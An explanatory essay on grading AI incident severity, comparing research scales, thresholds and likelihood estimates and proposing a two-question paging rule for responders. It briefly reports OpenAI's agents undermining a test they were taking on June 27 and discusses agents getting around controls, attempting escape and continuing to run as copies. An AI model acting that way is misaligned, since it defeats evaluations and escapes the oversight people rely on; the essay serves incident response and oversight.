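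The levels from Boston and colleagues would fit both cases well. The advice from Meta's agent was materially wrong, which is an L2, and the L2 rule requires a person to review the work before anyone relies on it. OpenAI's agents were undermining the test they were taking, which is arguably an L1, and the L1 rule is to stop. But someone has to notice a failure before grading it. Nobody at Meta seems to have known the advice was wrong until an employee had followed it, so a correct grade would have come too late. OpenAI's staff did notice, and a rule to stop would have helped them on June 27.

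### Untested thresholds and unknown likelihoods

None of these scales has a record of use in real emergencies. Gomez and colleagues applied their own criteria to ten incidents they chose themselves, and varied the details to see when the outcome would change. This is a good way to find gaps, but it can't show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm, because nearly all the incidents were notable enough to make the news or enter a public database. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might reach different conclusions, and they recommend exercises with a wider group.

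Even closely related scales have different thresholds. Level 4 covers financial losses of up to $100 billion in Thompson's slides, but only up to $10 billion in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A loss of $50 billion would be level 4 on the first scale and presumably level 5 on the second. This difference suggests that the thresholds are conventions rather than measurements. Few companies will ever need to grade a loss that large, so a company should set its own thresholds lower and use its past incidents to check that each level would get a reasonable share of them.

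Thresholds can also be too vague to test. Gomez and colleagues cite the EU AI Act's category for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, which a responder can't assess in the middle of the night. They recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes in advance. The payroll company, for example, might count the people whose payslips a stranger could have opened.

Likelihood is harder to assess. Grading a near miss requires an estimate of how probable the worse outcome was, and for new behavior by AI agents there are few past cases to count. Boston and colleagues designed their method to combine severity with probability and exposure, meaning how much of the system a failure affects and for how long. They tested it on severity alone because a single simulated system couldn't supply the other two. Thompson reports that experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from each of the top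 AI risks at 7% to 22% over five years, but an engineer can't learn much about one alert from a forecast for a whole category of risk.

Companies may be tempted to get around this by multiplying a rough probability by the severity level. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), which analyzes incidents that MIT rated from 0 to 5, points out that such levels give an order and don't show that the steps between them are equal. The difference can reverse a ranking. Compare a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, which is level 4, with a 10% chance of a $5,000 loss, which is level 1:

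| | Chance × level | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of losing $1 billion | 0.04 | $10 million |
| 10% chance of losing $5,000 | 0.10 | $500 |

Multiplying by the level makes the trivial problem look more than twice as important as the serious one.

Responders often need to know only whether the probability is high enough to make the cautious choice cheaper on average. If pausing a test wastes $20,000 of computing time and letting a real escape continue would cost $2 million, pausing is cheaper whenever the chance of a real escape is above about 1%. An engineer who can't say whether the chance is 5% or 50% can still make the right decision. The estimate matters more when pausing is expensive, for example if the agent is running a service that customers depend on.

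### Extra work during an emergency

Responders already argue about severity when they have only one scale. In the QCon San Francisco talk listing *What Is Incident Severity, but a Lie Agreed Upon?* (2026), Em Ruppe, an incident commander at the financial company Chime, asks whether companies settle the severity during the incident and whether they know how their levels differ. Adding eight criteria, a harm scale and a separate grade for control would give responders more to disagree about.

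The order of the April criteria would also be a problem, because the first is whether AI helped cause the incident, and responders may not know that for days. Gomez and colleagues allow assessors to record how confident they are, but discarded the ricin plot, in which AI's role was unconfirmed. That may be reasonable for governments looking at an incident afterwards, but a company should let a suspected AI cause pass the first test. Otherwise it will drop incidents when it knows least about them.

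Most of the criteria can wait for the post-incident review. During the incident, an engineer could answer two questions:

- Has an agent got around a control, or tried to?
- Is that agent, or another copy of it, still running?

If the answer to both is yes, the engineer pages someone who can pause the agents. The harm grade does not change, and nobody has to decide at 2:00 whether the agent meant to do it or how many countries it might affect. Under this rule, an engineer would have paged someone on June 27, when OpenAI's responders already knew both answers.

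They would also produce false alarms, because agents often hit permission limits. An agent that tries to open a file, gets an error and moves on has not tried to get around the limit, but monitoring software may not distinguish this from a real attempt. The company would have to define what counts as an attempt, and under practice 2.1 it should do so in advance.

A company can easily test whether its definitions work. Gomez and colleagues worked through real incidents and found that some of their own thresholds were hard to apply. A company could do the same by giving several engineers the facts OpenAI's staff had on June 27, without saying what happened next, and timing how long each takes to choose a grade. If half of them would let the test continue, the scale needs rewriting.
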